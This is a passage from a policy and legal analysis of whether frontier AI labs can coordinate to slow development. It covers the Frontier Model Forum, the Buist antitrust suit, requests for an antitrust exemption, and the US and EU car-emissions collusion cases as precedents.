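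The Forum's nearest thing to a rule on pace is in its membership criteria, published in 2024, which require a company to have safety reviews that "may lead to the delay or suspension of model deployment". This is easy to satisfy, because a company can meet it even if its reviews have never delayed a deployment, and it does not mention delays to training. Anthropic dropped its general commitment to pause in February 2026 and was still a member in June.

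On 4 June, the day Anthropic published its essay on slowing or pausing frontier development, the Forum's director, Chris Meserole, testified before a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives. In *Written Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026), he argued that the cyber abilities of the newest models followed a long-standing trend. In early 2025, researchers had predicted that the best score on a software engineering benchmark would rise from roughly 60% to 87% by early 2026. The leading models at the start of 2026 scored around 80%, and Anthropic's Mythos later reached 93%. The prediction was good, but it does not show whether the pace is safe, because steady progress can still be too fast for safeguards to keep up.

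Meserole declined to advocate any particular policy, in line with the Forum's rule against lobbying. The same rule would make it hard for the Forum to campaign for a pacing law. Forum members have raised pacing elsewhere. For example, Stan reports that Altman told the UN Security Council on 23 September that OpenAI would slow down.

Training dates and release plans do not obviously belong in any of the three categories of information covered by the Forum's information-sharing agreement, and none of the agreement's nine permitted uses is to check whether a rival is holding back. Labs that wanted to monitor a common waiting period could copy the Forum's secure channel, but they would probably need to sign a new agreement.

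### Why three members planned another body

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all belong to the Forum. The public summaries of their plan for SAFA do not explain why they wanted a separate organisation, but the two bodies' functions suggest one reason.

| Subject | The Forum | SAFA, as reported in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents | Confidential, voluntary exchange among members | Standards for reporting incidents |
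| Testing | Publishes methods and pays for research | Standards for tests before release |
| Auditors | Published a report on outside assessments | Would certify auditors |

SAFA would judge whether companies and auditors met a standard, whereas the Forum helps companies learn from one another. Combining the two jobs could make the Forum's work harder. Its May brief warns that companies will share less if sharing a problem can trigger a duty to report it formally. On that reasoning, it makes sense for labs to share near misses in confidence with one organisation and report serious incidents to another.

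Starting with three companies also avoids needing the consent of Amazon, Meta and Microsoft. If each company independently had an 80% chance of approving a draft, the chance that all of them would approve it would fall from 51% with three companies to 26% with six. Meta may be less likely than that to approve, given Zuckerberg's objections to the administration's planned regulator. However, the Forum may not need unanimity to act, which would weaken this explanation.

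The Forum would also struggle to look independent, because its overseers are policy staff from the companies being assessed. A new body could have a different kind of board, but it is undecided whether SAFA will. If the three labs keep control of SAFA, outsiders will have the same reason to doubt its independence.

In June, Meserole advised Congress to strengthen existing channels for sharing information rather than create new ones, because it would be faster to build on trusted relationships. His advice did not cover standards. By then, INCITS, an accredited American standards developer, had begun work on managing frontier risks. ANSI's *Help Shape Standards for Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) invited industry, government, universities and civil society to join that project, and quoted Meserole in support of it. So the three labs were planning SAFA while a more open process on much the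 same subject was under way.

### How useful the Forum is

The best argument for the Forum is that researchers cannot safely publish some of what rivals need to know. For example, a public description of a working jailbreak helps attackers as well as defenders. A contribution to an online discussion, *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem*, adds that a lab's legal and communications staff might be more willing to let researchers share sensitive safety work with other labs than publish it. The same contributor complains that the full agreement is not public, so outsiders cannot tell whether or how anyone would enforce it.

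The Forum relies on trust and has no known penalties, which suits its present work of sharing information much better than it would suit a pacing agreement. A lab that expects punishment for what it reveals will reveal less, and a warning can help the lab's rivals without doing the lab much harm. With a pacing agreement, a lab could gain by breaking it.

Membership is a more serious limitation. Musk's AI company, Mistral and all the Chinese developers are outside the Forum, so a warning sent only to members will miss some companies that need it. The Forum said in February that it planned to pilot sharing with other frontier AI companies, and in May it was still working on this. Wider membership would make the warnings more useful, but members might then share less, particularly with a company they suspected of copying their models.

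Critics can also fairly call the Forum slow, since 20 months passed between its launch and the signing of the information-sharing agreement. Outsiders also have only the Forum's word that the agreement works. Confidentiality is a good reason not to describe individual flaws, but the Forum could still publish how many warnings members exchanged and how quickly they fixed the problems.

The Forum has a stronger claim than an informal group to offer a lawful channel, because company lawyers helped design the agreement and its limits. But the legal boundaries are still uncertain. Fifteen months after the members signed, Meserole asked for clear guidance on what companies may share under antitrust and export control law, and said it would be especially valuable on adversarial distillation.

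## The antitrust suit and the request for an exemption

On 18 September 2026, four consumers filed an antitrust suit against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (Musk's company, formerly xAI), alleging that they had agreed to slow down AI. Most of a working group's safety work is probably lawful. An agreement to delay training or releases is much riskier legally, and the labs may not be able to defend it by arguing that it makes people safer. Policy staff can make their employer liable for agreeing to a slowdown, even though they usually cannot commit it to one.

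### What Section 1 prohibits

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 outlaws every "contract, combination ... or conspiracy, in restraint of trade". Almost any contract restrains trade a little, so since 1911 the Supreme Court has limited the ban to unreasonable restraints. A plaintiff must prove that separate companies made an agreement and that it restrained competition unreasonably. The Justice Department can prosecute serious violations as crimes, and customers who lose money can sue for three times their loss.

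A company that slows down alone has not agreed to anything, so Section 1 does not apply. Anthropic was free to postpone its training run by six weeks, and OpenAI is free to read about the delay and copy it, as long as each makes its own decision.

An agreement does not have to be written down or enforceable. In *Monsanto v. Spray-Rite* (1984), the Supreme Court described it as "a conscious commitment to a common scheme". Courts can infer one from companies' behavior. In *Interstate Circuit* (1939), a cinema chain sent eight film distributors the same letter, which named all eight as recipients and demanded that they set minimum ticket prices for later showings of their films. The distributors largely complied. Nobody proved that they had discussed it, but the Court inferred an agreement because each knew that the others had received the demand and that the plan would work only if all of them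 took part.

Similar behaviour by rivals is not enough by itself to prove an illegal agreement. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), customers complained that regional telephone companies had stayed out of one another's territories. The Supreme Court dismissed the case because each company had its own reasons to stay in its territory. Plaintiffs therefore look for further evidence, such as a decision that would make no business sense unless rivals had promised to do the same. Meetings alone rarely provide such evidence. The federal appeals court for California and neighbouring states held in *In re Musical Instruments* (2015) that taking part in trade association meetings does not itself suggest an illegal agreement.

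Public statements can also expose a company to antitrust action. In 2004, the chief executive of Valassis, which published coupon inserts for newspapers, used a call with investors to set out terms on which the company would end a price war with its only rival. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law alongside the Justice Department, treated this as an invitation to collude, and Valassis settled in 2006. The FTC acted under its own statute, so it did not have to show that the rival had accepted, as a case under Section 1 would require.

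This distinction affects how labs word their promises. "We will wait 14 days" describes one company's own conduct, while "We will wait if you do" is closer to an offer. Anthropic's June statement, which made a pause conditional on other developers doing the same, probably carried more legal risk than the delay it announced in November, although the delay was a greater sacrifice. Conditional promises are also the natural way to escape a prisoner's dilemma, which is one reason competition law and pacing are hard to reconcile.

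#### How staff can make a company liable

Marking a draft as subject to executive approval helps keep it from becoming a binding contract. The marking gives weaker protection under Section 1, because two companies can reach an illegal understanding without a binding contract.

Keeping talks below chief executive level also offers limited protection. In *United States v. Hilton Hotels* (1972), a purchasing agent at a hotel in Portland, Oregon, threatened to stop buying from a supplier that would not contribute to a local association. His managers had told him not to take part in the boycott, and it was against company policy. The appeals court still upheld Hilton's conviction because he had acted within the scope of his job. If policy leads from two labs settle on a release delay and their colleagues then follow it, a court could find an agreement even if no chief executive saw the text. If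 the executives reject the draft and each lab releases its model when it had originally planned, a court would have much less basis for finding an agreement.

#### Plainly unlawful restraints and the rule of reason

Courts condemn some agreements between competitors without examining their effects. These include agreements to fix prices, divide up customers or limit output. Lawyers call them *per se* violations, and a defendant cannot avoid liability by showing that the agreed price was fair.

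Courts judge most other restraints by their overall effect on competition, which is the rule of reason. The Supreme Court set out the usual steps in *Ohio v. American Express* (2018):

1. The plaintiff shows that the agreement substantially harmed competition in a particular market.
2. The defendant then offers a reason why the agreement helps competition, for example by making a better product possible.
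3. The plaintiff can answer that the companies could have got the same benefit in a less restrictive way.

It is hard to predict how a court would classify a joint delay in training. Plaintiffs would call it a limit on output, since the labs would be supplying less new capability than they could. The labs would reply that judges should automatically condemn only the kinds of restraint they know well, and that no court has much experience of competitors slowing a technology because they fear it. I expect many judges would be reluctant to condemn the delay without looking at its effects, but the labs would then have to explain how it helps competition, which is difficult.

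### Why safety is not a simple defence

The main obstacle is *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society had about 69,000 members, and its code of ethics barred them from discussing fees with a potential client until the client had chosen an engineer. The society argued that price competition would push engineers to bid too low and then cut corners, which would make buildings and bridges less safe.

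The Supreme Court accepted that competition might lead some suppliers to sell inferior work. It still ruled against the society, because Congress had already chosen competition. In the Court's words, the policy of the Sherman Act "precludes inquiry into the question whether competition is good or bad". A defendant can argue that an agreement promotes competition, but not that competition in its market is dangerous. The argument that competition is dangerous is one to make to Congress, in a request for an exception.

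The argument for pacing closely resembles the engineers' argument and, in court, amounts to a claim that competition is the problem. Amodei and the July signatories say that competition pushes labs to move faster than they can make their models safe, and that an agreement would relieve the pressure.

The labs could try to argue that the 1978 case differs from theirs because an unsafe bridge mainly harms the people who use it, whereas their leaders fear that AI will harm everyone, including people who never bought a subscription. That is a good reason for somebody to limit the pace, but it is a weaker reason to let the labs choose the limit, and the 1978 decision was mostly about who gets to choose.

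Labs would do better to describe the benefits in terms of competition. In *United States v. Brown University* (1993), universities had agreed on how much financial aid to offer students admitted by several of them. The appeals court told the trial judge to consider whether the agreement had improved the quality of education and widened students' choice. Labs could similarly argue that customers want safe models, and that a serious accident at one lab would reduce demand for all of them. This argument works quite well for a common test, which helps customers compare products, but less well for a joint delay, because customers who want a more cautiously developed model can buy one from a lab that chooses to be cautious.

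### Buist v. Anthropic

The four plaintiffs filed *Buist v. Anthropic PBC* in the federal court for the Northern District of California. Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'* places them in Florida and California. According to the Associated Press report by Huamani (2026), *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, the plaintiffs pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini and want to represent all paid US subscribers to those services. They claim that a coordinated slowdown reduces the value of these subscriptions.

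The complaint alleges a horizontal agreement, one between direct competitors, to improve their products more slowly. According to Stan (2026) in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, the complaint treats Amodei's essay of 12 September as an offer and the other leaders' replies as acceptance. The plaintiffs describe the agreement as "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". They rely only on press reports and public statements by named executives, and have no leaked emails or minutes. They want triple damages, an injunction and a jury trial.

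Most of the alleged coordination took place on 12 September, but the plaintiffs also allege that it began to take shape months earlier (Eastman, 2026, *Lawsuit Alleges Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google Made Illegal Agreement*). The earlier period may matter more, because four public statements on one day look a lot like a debate, while courts sometimes infer agreements from contact like private talks between three of the companies. Lehane confirmed on 15 September that OpenAI had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

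The plaintiffs emphasize Amodei's remark that some safety conversations would need a waiver, which they present as proof that the companies knew they were coordinating. They also emphasize Altman's reply two days later that OpenAI did not need to wait for one, which they present as proof of intent. I think this argument is weaker than it sounds. A careful company might ask for a waiver even if it thought its plans were lawful, because even winning an antitrust case can be expensive. Altman's remark was about starting safety work, much of which a lab can do alone.

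The suit does not depend on the danger being exaggerated. The plaintiffs do not claim in their complaint that the companies' safety concerns are fake, and their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, told the press that AI "could kill us all" if private agreements between the companies control its safety. The plaintiffs also do not object to the companies asking the government for regulation or for an exemption. They give up little by conceding this, because the Supreme Court has protected joint lobbying from antitrust claims since *Noerr* (1961), even when the lobbying is meant to hurt rivals. Staff from several labs can therefore safely draft a pacing law together and present it to Congress, but they cannot safely agree to follow the draft before it passes.

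#### The likely defences

The September reports describe the case only at its filing, when the companies had not commented, so any account of their defence is a forecast. The companies will probably start by denying that there was an agreement. None of the four leaders named a date, a length of delay or a capability threshold on 12 September, so it is hard to state what they are supposed to have agreed. Altman's promise to adopt embedded evaluators was specific, but it did not limit OpenAI's pace. The case against SpaceXAI looks weakest, because it rests largely on Musk's brief reply to the essay and no report places his company in the working group.

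The companies can also argue that nobody has suffered a loss. The subscribers sued six days after the essay, before any slowdown could have affected a product, and Anthropic and OpenAI both released record-breaking models in November. Under Section 1 the agreement itself is the offence, even if nobody carries it out, but private plaintiffs seeking damages must show that it caused them a loss. The best evidence for this defence is that the labs' leaders endorsed a slower pace and then did not slow down.

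Anthropic's later delay helps the plaintiffs a little, since they could present it as the company carrying out its part of an agreement. But the other defendants have announced no matching delay. If Anthropic gave up six weeks of a short lead while its rivals gave up nothing, it probably made the decision independently.

OpenAI may also have a procedural defence. For years its consumer terms have required individual arbitration for most disputes, which could keep many subscribers out of a class action.

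The first test in such a case is normally a motion to dismiss, in which the judge assumes the alleged facts are true and asks whether they plausibly amount to an illegal agreement. I suspect that the public statements alone would not be enough, and that the case depends on whether the judge thinks the private talks suggest something more than a plan for a standards body. If the case survives, the plaintiffs can demand internal documents, including the working group's drafts and messages. The group's members should therefore assume that a jury may read what they write to one another.

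#### What the threat of a suit does to the labs' incentives

Even a small proven loss per subscriber could be expensive for the defendants. Suppose 20 million subscribers each pay $20 a month, and a jury finds that an unlawful slowdown made a year's subscription worth 1% less (these numbers are invented). They paid $4.8 billion over the year, so they lost $48 million, and triple damages come to $144 million. A court can make any one of the defendants pay the whole sum.

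The threat also changes the two-lab example. In the stag-hunt version, holding back together was worth 3 to each lab and racing alone 2.5, and a lab had to be more than two-thirds confident in its rival before it would hold back. If holding back together carries an expected legal cost of L for each lab, the required confidence becomes 1/(1.5 − L). If L is 0.2, it rises from 67% to 77%. If L is 0.5 or more, no amount of confidence is enough, because racing alone is at least as good as holding back together. A lab that decides on its own to hold back, without an agreement, avoids most of this cost, but it has to guess what its rival will do.

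### Which working-group business is risky

A working group can handle most safety topics with little legal risk if it avoids the members' commercial plans. The ratings below are a rough guide, since the details and the size of the companies can change them.

| What the labs do | Effect on competition | Legal risk |
|---|---|---|
| Share a vulnerability | Usually makes every lab's product better | Low |
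| Agree a common test method | Helps customers compare models, but could disadvantage some developers | Low if use is optional, higher if rivals cannot sell without passing |
| Exchange release dates | Reduces the pressure to hurry | High |
| Agree a cap on training or a joint delay | Directly limits what the labs produce | Highest, possibly a *per se* violation |

Sharing a vulnerability has the most official support. In 2000, the Justice Department told the Electric Power Research Institute, a research body for electricity companies, that it did not intend to challenge a plan for those companies to exchange information about cyber threats. In 2014, the department and the FTC issued a general statement that competition law should not prevent legitimate sharing of this kind. They reasoned that the information is technical and reveals little to a rival about prices or plans. Information about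 a jailbreak is similar. The antitrust risk would increase if a lab attached a condition, such as requiring the recipient to delay its own model until everyone has fixed the flaw.

A common test method restricts nobody if each lab decides for itself what to do with the results. The labs risk violating antitrust law if they agree to refuse to deal with a developer that fails, or choose a test that suits their own models. Gomez's cartel accusation is more plausible in either of those cases than against a shared method for rating jailbreaks. Congress has given standards bodies some statutory protection, but an informal working group may not qualify for it.

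Exchanging release dates can slow competition even if nobody agrees to wait. Suppose labs A and B both plan to release a model in March because each fears that the other will. If A learns that B cannot be ready before June, A can wait until late May and still be first. People who want slower AI would welcome the delay because A can use it for safety work, but a competition lawyer would object that customers wait about two months longer for A's model. Courts usually judge information exchanges under the rule of reason, but they are more suspicious when there are few competitors and the information concerns future plans, and both conditions apply here.

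This is a serious problem for pacing, because the talks most useful for building trust between labs are among the riskiest.

A shared evaluator such as METR can reduce the legal risk if each lab sets its own waiting period and the evaluator reports only on past conduct, because the labs then exchange no plans. This is slower than talking directly, and it becomes an agreement if the labs negotiate the waiting periods first.

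The plaintiffs in *Buist* say they have found a cap on training or a joint delay. The closest precedent is probably the government's 1969 case against American car makers, which also concerned an alleged joint delay of a technology with public benefits. A draft that nobody has adopted is less dangerous than an agreement, but staff who want to work on a cap would be much safer drafting it as a proposal for legislation.

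### The request for an exemption

In his essay, Amodei asked the government to mediate talks between labs, or at least to enable them by issuing "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption from antitrust liability, which would let them pursue a coordinated slowdown. A waiver that covers only conversations would leave the labs exposed to antitrust liability as soon as they acted on what they had discussed.

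Altman's view that OpenAI need not wait for an exemption is probably right for sharing information about flaws, developing tests, and anything a lab does alone. Relying on that view for a joint delay would be risky.

In the administration's "moat-digging" charge, a moat is an advantage that protects a company's profits from rivals. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chair, had made a fuller version of the argument on 15 September. Godoy (2026) reports in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* that Ferguson said "all of my alarm bells go off" when companies ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time. Regulation could protect the leading labs from newcomers by making it expensive to enter the market, and an exemption could let the labs stop competing with each other.

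Ferguson was giving his personal opinion, and he did not name Anthropic. His argument is persuasive against a broad exemption combined with expensive licensing. It is much weaker against a narrow exemption, since a law that lets labs warn each other about a jailbreak keeps nobody out of the market. It also leaves open what should happen if the labs are right that competition is making them careless. The government could set the pace instead, but the administration opposes that as well.

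Two Republican senators rejected an exemption on the same day, according to a Politico report that Mark (2026) reposted in *Smackdown for AI companies seeking ‘antitrust exemption’*. Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would let three or four such powerful companies collude. Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, told the companies that "if you're about to destroy the world, how about, don't". Cruz's suggestion is lawful because each lab can stop by itself, but a lab that does so loses its lead to the others. An exemption is supposed to solve that problem.

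Congress had been more receptive earlier in the year. Gold (2026) reports in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had secured a narrow exemption for AI companies in the annual defence policy bill before the September argument began. No exemption had become law by 18 September, when the *Buist* plaintiffs filed their complaint. This suggests that a narrow exemption has some support in Congress if it is not accompanied by a call to slow the industry down.

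Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption a ruse, though they also see a way to structure safety talks until Washington provides better leadership. The labs' motives are hard to establish from outside and may not matter much, because a sincere lab and a cynical one would benefit equally from a broad exemption. Congress would do better to look at what the exemption's text permits.

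The White House Accord of 29 September did not substitute for an exemption, because official encouragement of this sort gives little protection from antitrust liability. In *Socony-Vacuum* (1940), oil companies argued that federal officials had known about and tacitly approved their scheme to support petrol prices. The Supreme Court held that only approval given in the way Congress had prescribed could protect them. The same reasoning would apply to the White House's reported advice that the three labs reach agreement within the industry.

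### What each remedy would do

The options differ most in whom they would stop from suing.

| Remedy | Who provides it | What it protects against |
|---|---|---|
| No change | Nobody | Nothing, though lawful cooperation can continue |
| Business review letter | Justice Department | A suit by the department over the plan it reviewed, for as long as it holds to its view |
| Agency guidance | Justice Department and FTC | Much uncertainty about how the agencies would treat common kinds of cooperation |
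| Narrow statute | Congress | Any suit the statute covers, if the companies meet its conditions |
| Supervised talks | Government, using powers from Congress | Suits over actions within an approved agreement |

In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, Evan Miller, a lawyer at Vinson & Elkins, argues that even without an exemption, labs have more room for collective safety work than the debate about a waiver suggests. He points to several existing routes that offer different degrees of protection and oversight. The Forum's information-sharing agreement supports his argument, because six competitors have operated it since 2025 without an exemption.

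A **business review letter** is the Justice Department's written answer to a company that asks whether the department would challenge a plan. The company must describe the plan fully and supply the relevant documents. If the department has no objection, it replies that it has no present intention to sue, but it can change its mind later. It normally publishes the request and the answer.

The process can be fast. In the spring of 2020, the department and the FTC promised to answer requests about pandemic work within seven days of receiving the necessary information, and the department took only weeks to clear joint efforts to supply protective equipment. SAFA looks like a suitable candidate, because its founders could submit a charter before they adopt it. But the letters cover only proposed conduct, so they would not protect past talks. A letter also would not bind subscribers, who could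 still sue after the department cleared SAFA. It would help the labs persuade the judge but would not decide the case.

Asking for a letter also takes more authority than negotiating a draft, because someone has to approve disclosing the company's plans to the government and then to the public. That approval probably has to come from the general counsel and the chief executive.

Labs may also doubt that the department's view would stay the same. Law360's *Woodward Running DOJ Antitrust Division Alarms Observers* reports that Stanley Woodward, the associate attorney general, took direct oversight of the division that writes these letters, without any formal announcement. The FTC raises a similar doubt. ABC News' *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police* (2026) quotes Lina Khan, who chaired the agency under President Biden, as saying that, by the current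 chair's own account, Trump alone decides what it does. If she is right, a president who opposes a slowdown can effectively decide how the FTC answers any question about one.

**Agency guidance** would apply to everyone, including small developers that cannot afford to request a letter. The agencies could publish something like the table of risks above, with examples. They withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024, and a set written for AI safety would help staff know which topics to avoid. But guidance cannot change the law. If *Professional Engineers* rules out safety as a justification for a joint delay, a court can still find one illegal even if the agencies promise not to sue.

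#### The Chamber of Commerce panel

In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce consulted antitrust experts about rival firms that agree to slow down or coordinate the release of new capabilities for safety reasons. It asked whether existing law can already deal with such agreements or whether the companies need an exemption or guidance. Most of the experts preferred guidance (*AI & Antitrust*, 2026).

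A few saw no need for an exemption. One thought that a standards organisation could work within current law, but admitted that fear of lawsuits might discourage some useful cooperation. Another wanted the government to regulate frontier models in advance instead, arguing that the major developers had shown that they lack the incentive to keep people safe.

Respondents most often rejected an exemption but welcomed guidance, including prompt replies to requests for business review letters. One of this group warned that industries have long used safety to justify anticompetitive standards. Another wished they had more confidence in today's agencies. At least one person would accept either an exemption or guidance for explicit coordination, fearing a slippery slope without one.

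One respondent objected to the first position, arguing that it would let agencies and courts weigh safety against lost competition, which *Professional Engineers* arguably forbids, and that advocates of other social goals would soon demand the same treatment. The respondent also preferred guidance to a statute, because agencies can correct guidance more easily when the technology changes.

The Chamber quotes its experts anonymously and gives no count, so the panel is better evidence of the range of views than of their popularity. Its preferred remedy, guidance, would probably be enough for sharing vulnerabilities and running common tests. But the Chamber asked about a joint delay, and the objection based on *Professional Engineers* suggests that this would require action by Congress, which nearly all the panel wanted to avoid.

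#### A narrow statute or supervised talks

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 is a useful model for a narrow statute. It protects companies from antitrust claims when they exchange cyber threat information for defensive purposes, but does not permit them to fix prices, divide markets or exchange "information regarding future competitive planning". An AI version would protect the exchange of information about jailbreaks and warnings about dangerous capabilities, but not release dates, so it would do little directly to help labs coordinate on pace.

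Statutes like this often expire. *Industry groups want cyber threat-sharing law renewed through defense authorization bill* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that banks, utilities and other industries were asking Congress in November to extend the law's liability protections through 2035. A lab that built a safety programme around a temporary exemption would have to plan for the exemption to expire.

The conditions in an exemption can also be disputed in court. After the *Brown University* case, Congress let universities agree on common principles for financial aid if they admitted students without considering their ability to pay. In 2022, former students sued 17 universities, alleging that some had favoured the children of wealthy donors and so had never qualified for the exemption. By early 2024, ten of the universities had agreed to pay $284 million in total, without admitting wrongdoing. An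 exemption for labs that slow down "for safety" would invite similar disputes, so it should depend on a condition that outsiders can check, such as an evaluator's finding that a model has passed a stated threshold.

Labs could go further in government-supervised talks, without a new statute. Section 708 of the Defense Production Act lets the government sponsor voluntary agreements between competitors for national defence, a term that includes protecting critical infrastructure. The attorney general must first find that no less anticompetitive agreement could achieve the same purpose. Officials oversee the meetings and keep records, and companies that act within the approved agreement get a defence against antitrust suits. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used this power in 2020 to let suppliers of medical equipment coordinate during the pandemic.

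Policy staff could do much the same work in such talks as they do now, but with a government official present. It is arguable whether a limit on the pace of AI would count as national defence, though the danger of AI-driven attacks on power grids and banks makes the claim easier to defend. The larger obstacle is that the government has to sponsor the agreement. A US exemption also would not bind competition authorities in Europe, where all the defendants sell their products.

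## Car makers' technical talks on emissions: the cases of 1969 and 2021

Competition authorities have twice accused rival car makers of using joint technical work to hold back cleaner cars. The American case of 1969 ended in a settlement before any court had heard evidence. The European case of 2021 ended in a finding of infringement and €875 million in fines. It is the more worrying case for staff at AI labs, because the talks made the companies liable even though they never adopted the common design they had discussed.

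### The American suit

By the 1950s, researchers had identified car exhaust as a major source of smog in Los Angeles, and the county and then California began trying to regulate it (Ate Up With Motor, *Before the Muskie Act*). The car makers worked on the problem together through their trade association. In 1955 they signed a cross-licensing agreement that let each company use the others' pollution-control patents without paying royalties.

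An agreement like this can speed up a technology or slow it down. If General Motors invented a better valve, Ford could fit it at once, which would reduce air pollution. But General Motors would have less reason to pay for the research, since it would gain neither royalties nor a lead over Ford.

The federal government had encouraged the companies to cooperate, according to Time's *Autos*. But in January 1969 the Justice Department sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and the association for "hindering and delaying" pollution controls since 1953. It named seven smaller manufacturers as co-conspirators but did not sue them.

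The department alleged that the companies had agreed not to compete on pollution control, to limit what they paid outsiders for patents, and to install new equipment only on a date that suited them all. It said that in 1961 the companies agreed not to fit cars sold outside California with a device that captures engine gases until the 1963 model year, although they could have done so a year earlier. In 1964 they allegedly agreed to try to delay exhaust controls in California until the 1967 model year. California insisted on 1966, and the companies met that deadline.

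The 1964 allegation is the most relevant to technical staff. Regulators often have to ask companies' engineers what is feasible, so engineers who agree on a pessimistic answer can slow a technology even if they have no power over their employers' product plans.

None of this went to trial. The department had already decided against criminal charges, and the companies settled the civil suit without admitting guilt or paying a fine. The U.S. District Court for the Central District of California's *Modified Final Judgment* (1982) dates the original consent decree, a court-enforceable settlement, to 29 October 1969, and records that the parties agreed to the 1982 changes before any testimony and without a finding on any issue of fact. The case is therefore evidence of what the department believed and what the companies would accept to end the suit, but it does not establish that they delayed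 anything or how a court would have classified any delay.

The decree ended the patent agreement and required the companies to license the patents free of charge to anyone who asked. It also barred them from sharing confidential emission-control technology or taking a joint position before regulators, according to Environmental Law Reporter's *United States v. Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association of the United States, Inc* (1982). These bans also prevented some useful cooperation, since a company with a better device could no longer explain it privately to a rival.

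The year after the companies settled with the department, Washington and 14 other states brought their own case against the same defendants (State of Washington, 1970), and private plaintiffs also sued.

### What the European car makers agreed

The European case concerned selective catalytic reduction, which injects a urea solution called AdBlue into diesel exhaust to neutralise nitrogen oxides, pollutants that damage the lungs. Using more AdBlue can remove more of these pollutants, but the driver then has to refill the tank more often or the car needs a bigger tank.

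Engineers from Daimler, BMW, Volkswagen, Audi and Porsche discussed car technology in regular meetings known as the "circle of five". The European Commission's *Streszczenie decyzji Komisji* (2021), the Polish version of the official summary of its decision, describes what happened between 25 June 2009 and 1 October 2014:

- On the first of those dates, the companies agreed to use small AdBlue tanks in Europe that would last 10,000 km. For most manufacturers this meant a tank of 8 to 10 litres.
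- In 2011 they confirmed that they would move to smaller tanks in the medium term.
- They exchanged tank sizes, refill ranges and assumed AdBlue consumption for their various models.
- They signalled to one another that they would not try to clean exhaust better than the law required.
- On the last date, they confirmed at a meeting that they could not agree on a uniform tank.

By agreeing on tank size and range, the companies also limited how much AdBlue a car could use, and so how well it could clean its exhaust. They assumed that a car would use 0.8 to 1.0 litres of AdBlue per 1,000 km, so 8 to 10 litres would last 10,000 km. If a company wanted to clean better by using 1.5 litres per 1,000 km, a 10-litre tank would run dry after about 6,700 km, and the company would have to break with either the agreed tank size or the agreed range.

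The companies kept to very little of this. Their tanks remained much larger than the ones they had discussed, and Volkswagen put them at two to three times the size, according to WhichCar. In *Antitrust investigation against automotive manufacturers*, Rebstock reports BMW's explanation that it chose larger tanks because the network of AdBlue pumps would not be ready in time. The Commission found an infringement even though five years of talks had not produced a common tank.

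The fines depended heavily on when each company came forward.

| Company | Cooperation with the investigation | Fine |
|---|---|---|
| Daimler | Reported the conduct in December 2015 | None, instead of about €727 million |
| Volkswagen group | Applied for leniency in July 2016 and got 45% off | €502 million |
| BMW | Did not apply for leniency | €373 million |

All three companies also settled, which earned a further 10% reduction. The Commission started from each company's 2013 sales of new diesel cars with the system. It multiplied 16% of that figure by 5.27 years, then added another 16% as a deterrent, which came to about one year's sales (0.16 × 6.27 = 1.003). It then cut this by 20% because it had never before punished a cartel solely for limiting technical development. After the settlement discount, BMW paid about 72% of a year's relevant sales. BMW says the talks had no influence on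 its products.

Immunity like Daimler's makes any secret, unlawful pact between labs much harder to trust, because a nervous participant can escape the fine by reporting the others first, and the others know this. It does not make lawful safety talks any riskier.

The final decision was narrower than the charges the Commission brought in 2019. Wolters Kluwer's *Uncharted legal territory* explains that the Commission had also accused the companies of holding back particle filters for petrol cars, and had dated the diesel conduct from 2006. It dropped the filter charge and the earlier years. Emails from 2006 have since appeared in a London case brought by about 1.6 million diesel owners. In one, according to heise online's *Dieselgate*, Volkswagen said that one manufacturer acting alone would hurt them all. Mercedes-Benz, formerly Daimler, says the London claims are unfounded.

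### Who attended and what they could commit to

The official summary identifies the participants by company but not by name or rank, so it does not prove that junior engineers could make such a deal or that senior executives made this one.

Other accounts differ. Transport & Environment, a campaign group, calls the participants "senior representatives" in *Das Kartell, and why we can’t go on regulating the car industry*. Reuters reported that about 200 employees sat on 60 committees, covering everything from brakes to exhaust treatment (*German automakers may have colluded over diesel emissions treatment systems*, Lincoln Daily News). With that many people, most were probably specialists. But a 2006 DaimlerChrysler memo, quoted by heise online, called the dosing question "very political" and said the decision had to come "from the very top". The memo dates from three years before the period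 covered by the Commission's decision, so it is only weak evidence of who approved the 2009 agreement.

The seniority of the people involved would not have made much difference to liability. In *Slovenská sporiteľňa* (2013), a Slovak bank argued that the employee who met with its rivals had no authority to represent it. The EU's Court of Justice held that a company can be liable without proof of such authority, and observed that people who attend such meetings rarely have a mandate to break the law. European law is close to the American position in the Hilton Hotels case on this point.

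The Commission held Porsche liable as a direct participant for the whole period, even though, according to the summary, Porsche did not develop its own catalytic reduction systems during those years. A lab that sends someone to hear about rivals' plans might likewise be liable even if it has no comparable project of its own.

### Why no contract was needed

Article 101 of the EU treaty covers both agreements and "concerted practices", in which companies, without reaching an agreement, knowingly replace the risks of competition with practical cooperation.

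In *T-Mobile Netherlands* (2009), five Dutch mobile operators had met once and discussed cutting the commissions they paid to dealers. The Court of Justice held that a single meeting can be enough for unlawful coordination. If a company stays in the market after such an exchange, the law presumes that it takes account of what it heard, unless the company proves otherwise.

The car companies "removed the uncertainty" about whether a rival would clean emissions beyond the legal minimum, according to the press release reproduced in IAAF's *European Commission fines car manufacturers 875 million for restricting competition*. Each could then plan a small tank with less fear that a competitor would advertise a cleaner car. This is uncomfortable for advocates of pacing because the confidence in a rival's restraint that makes talks useful in the two-lab example could also be the main evidence against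 the labs.

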